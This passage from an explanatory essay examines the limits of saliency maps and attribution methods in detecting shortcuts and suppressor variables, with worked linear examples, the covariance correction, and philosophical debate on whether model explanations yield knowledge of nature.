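The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it, but they also gave it considerable importance when the network ignored it. For the dog photographs, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for networks that ignored it (0.76) than for networks that relied on it (0.71). When a map highlights a tag, a test like DeGrave's swap is therefore still needed to determine whether the network relies on it.

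The last row represents a user who has no images with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the shortcut in this case. Their numbers support this only for guided backpropagation, since the other methods gave clearly different maps for the two networks. But a difference alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, because Wörl's retrained networks also had very different maps without a planted one. Comparing pairs of normal networks would have shown how much difference to expect. A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, which is a simpler reason to doubt that maps would reveal the shortcut. When the shortcut was a blurred background, all the methods did poorly even on images with the blur.

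The group also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. SmoothGrad maps made people less confident in a network with a shortcut, but not enough to reject it. The median rating was 4 among people who saw only the network's predictions and 3 among those who also saw the maps. Warning people about possible shortcuts did not change either median. The only median below 3 came from people who were warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on concepts the user names in advance.

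*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut. This is a reasonable way to evaluate methods, but a hospital that has bought one network rarely has a second, shortcut-free version to compare it with.

### Suppressor variables

A shortcut at least predicts the label in the data collected. A network can also have good reason to use a feature that predicts nothing by itself. Suppose we want to know a quantity $z$ but can only measure it together with a disturbance $d$, which we can also measure separately:

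$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Let $z$ and $d$ be independent, each with a variance of 1. The best linear prediction from $x_1$ alone explains half of the variation in $z$, and $x_2$ alone explains none. Together they recover $z$ exactly:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The gradient is (1, −1), so the map gives both features the same importance. This correctly describes the model, because raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1. But $x_2$ is unrelated to $z$. It is a suppressor variable, and the model needs it to remove the disturbance from $x_1$.

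*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Suppose the level of some substance in the body indicates a disease. Its normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex affects the prediction may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

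*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that a model may use an attribute, called a suppressor, only to remove variation related to it from other features. Explanations that list what would have to change for a different prediction can also include suppressors, although changing them in reality would not affect the outcome. The paper concludes that methods that cannot tell suppressors from other features cannot answer causal questions.

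Removing suppressors from the model is usually a bad solution. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* gives reasons to keep them, including better predictions and more accurate coefficients for the other variables. In the example, dropping $x_2$ would make the map easier to read but leave half of the variation in $z$ unexplained.

The problem extends beyond gradients. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for the results of many popular methods on a two-class task with two features. When the noise in the two features was correlated, most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance.

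### A correction and its limits

For linear models, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in 2014, which Wilming and colleagues describe. It multiplies the model's weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, $x_1$ has a variance of 2, $x_2$ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

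The suppressor disappears from the corrected map. The map's values, 1 and 0, match the coefficients of $z$ in the equations for $x_1$ and $x_2$, so they show how the quantity of interest appears in each measurement. The original weights instead show how to extract that quantity from the measurements.

The product of the covariance matrix and the weights has a simple meaning:

$$\Sigma\,\mathbf{w} = \operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{x},\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

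The correction computes the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which a program can do directly, without forming a matrix covering every pair of features. Brain researchers use the correction widely. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to the connections between 400 brain regions. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, but keeps only the absolute values because the class labels, the model's regularization and correlations between brain sources can influence the signs.

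The corrected map no longer describes what the model uses. It assigns zero to $x_2$, which the model uses, and it can also give importance to a feature that the model ignores. If we add a third measurement, $x_3 = 2z$, but keep the model as $x_1 - x_2$, the corrected value for $x_3$ is 2, the largest of the three.

The correction also doesn't remove shortcuts. The letters on the X-rays varied with the diagnosis in the training data, so they would also vary with the output of a network that had learned the diagnosis from it. A covariance can't show whether such a link will hold at another hospital, or whether the feature is a cause of the disease, an effect of it or neither.

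Another limit, which matters more for deep networks, is that covariance detects only linear relations, one feature at a time. If two features are each 1 or −1 at random and the target is their product, covariance misses both. Wilming and colleagues propose counting a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the target, and they suggest a more general statistical test for nonlinear data. But in this example each feature by itself is independent of the product, so any test of single features would reject both. The rule would therefore exclude features that matter only in combination, as well as suppressors.

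If a model predicts perfectly, its output equals the target, and the corrected map is the covariance of each feature with the target, which anyone can compute without a model. For two classes, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the class averages. That difference also explained the early maps in the elliptic-curve study. The correction therefore makes a linear map safer to interpret partly by removing what the model added.

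### Equally accurate models with different maps

As the example of the two thermometers showed, equally accurate models can rely on different features. Which feature a model uses hardly matters with thermometers, but it matters a great deal if one feature is a sign of disease and the other is how hospital staff position sick patients.

Oh and Jin consider two models, one that relies on the disease and one that relies on the patient's position. If the two features match in every available patient, the models make identical predictions, so no measure of accuracy can distinguish them. Testing at more hospitals helps only if the features differ in some patients there. A faithful map would show which feature each model uses, but someone would still have to know which feature is the disease.

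Real features rarely agree perfectly, but near agreement is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the disease and the position agree in 99% of patients. Among 1,000 test patients, about ten would have the disease but the position of a healthy patient, or the reverse. Even if one model were right about all ten and the other wrong, their accuracies would differ by only one percentage point, which could easily be ordinary variation between training runs.

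DeGrave's group accounted for this variation by auditing hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. If only some of those models rely on a feature, even a perfectly faithful map of one model is weak evidence about nature.

Researchers can settle the question with a patient for whom the two features point to different diagnoses. Oh and Jin describe two ways to get such a case. Researchers can edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without changing the patient's position, or find a ward that positions all patients the same way. Both require knowledge from outside the model, either of what the disease looks like or of where the usual link between the features does not hold.

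### Can a better model or map close the gap?

Physicists have begun to use separate terms for understanding a model and connecting it to nature. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) calls a model interpretable if people can understand or approximate its inner workings, and explainable if they can relate it to what their field knows. The dispute is about whether understanding a model's inner workings can lead to knowledge of nature, and what else is needed.

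Oh and Jin argue that improving models and maps will never be enough to show how a phenomenon works. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither condition requires the model to work the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin imagine two models that predict the phenomenon perfectly for every input, only one of which works the same way as the phenomenon. Each can have a faithful explanation, so a scientist who trusts the explanation of the model that does work the same way has a true belief only by luck.

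This argument needs qualifying for gradient maps, because two models with the same output for every possible input also have the same output gradients, even if they work differently inside. If that output matches what nature would produce for every input, the gradient also correctly describes nature's sensitivity. The argument is therefore strongest against claims about internal mechanisms. In practice, nobody can check every input, and most data show what occurs together rather than what would happen if someone intervened. For example, a model's gradient can correctly describe how a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down would not cause one.

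One possible reply is that researchers can build knowledge of causes into the model so that its structure has to match the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but point out that the structure then comes from the researcher's assumptions and not from the map. They also accept maps as a source of possible explanations, but want those explanations supported by established theory, by similar systems whose workings are known, or by a test on the phenomenon itself. A proof provides such support in mathematics, and a physics-based model provided some of it in the study of storm Xynthia. Oh and Jin leave open how much support is enough.

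One of the two, Nick Oh, had earlier written the defence of post-hoc explanation that used the diabetes study as its main example. In it he answers critics such as Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such explanations only approximate a model and cannot provide genuine scientific understanding. Other critics say the explanations are unreliable, citing evidence such as the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that some attributions can do no better than guessing. Oh replies that science has always learned from simplifications that are not strictly true, so an approximate explanation is acceptable if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests.

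Oh relies partly on the philosopher Juan Durán, who argues that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can follow every step. Evidence of reliability can come from the soundness of the algorithm, expert assessments of its use in research, and acceptance by scientific communities. Oh also relies on Emily Sullivan's argument that a model's opacity matters less than how much evidence connects it to the phenomenon.

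The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because both require tests outside the model. But the defence treats reliability as part of the justification for claims about phenomena, whereas the later paper accepts it as justification for predictions but not for claims about causes or mechanisms. The COVID study better supports the later position, because at least one shortcut worked at both sets of hospitals.

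Rudin's preferred alternative, a model simple enough to read directly, doesn't solve this problem either. The formula $x_1 - x_2$ is easy to read, but people can still mistake it for evidence that $x_2$ is related to $z$.

### Agreement between methods

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose robustness as a basis for trust. They draw on the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If several explanation methods with different weaknesses give the same result, it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. Because all the methods could still be wrong together, Schuster and Boge also require each method to be robust by itself, giving consistent explanations for cases that are similar in relevant ways.

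The suppressor example passes both tests. Take $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, so that the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, the methods give:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley values | 4 | −3 |
| Occlusion | 4 | −3 |

All four methods show that $x_2$ matters to the model and lowers its output. Each is consistent, since the gradient is the same for every input and the other methods' values change smoothly. They describe the model correctly, but $x_2$ is unrelated to $z$.

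This means that agreement between methods can't replace evidence about nature. It does not refute Schuster and Boge, whose main concern is whether an explanation reflects the model's own processes. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods are not independent, and many attribution methods use the same gradients.

### Tests that an explanation could fail

*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) argues that explanations of AI models can help us understand real phenomena if researchers make them testable, like other scientific explanations. *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2025) similarly connects the case for explaining models to the search for systematic rules that others can reproduce and validate.

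One of Boge and Mosig's examples, from particle physics, involves no saliency map. Researchers wanted to know whether a network had worked out certain physical quantities from raw data. Some added the quantities to the training data, and performance hardly improved, which suggests that the network already had the information. Others statistically removed the information from the data, and performance fell sharply. The second result is stronger evidence that the network needed the information, though neither shows how the network stored or used it.

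Accurate prediction can leave the mechanism unexplained, as it did for ESM-2's protein contacts. Boge and Mosig make the same point about AlphaFold2, which learned from about 170,000 known structures. Its predictions show biologists a great deal about which shapes proteins have, but not why proteins fold that way.

Even a successful intervention may not reveal the mechanism, as the history of scurvy shows. The naval surgeon James Lind demonstrated in the eighteenth century that lemons cure the disease, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Boiling the juice, storing it in copper tubes, or replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes made the remedy much less effective. Lind's trial had not shown which part of the lemon cured scurvy, and researchers could explain the failures only after vitamin C was identified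 as the active substance in the 1930s.
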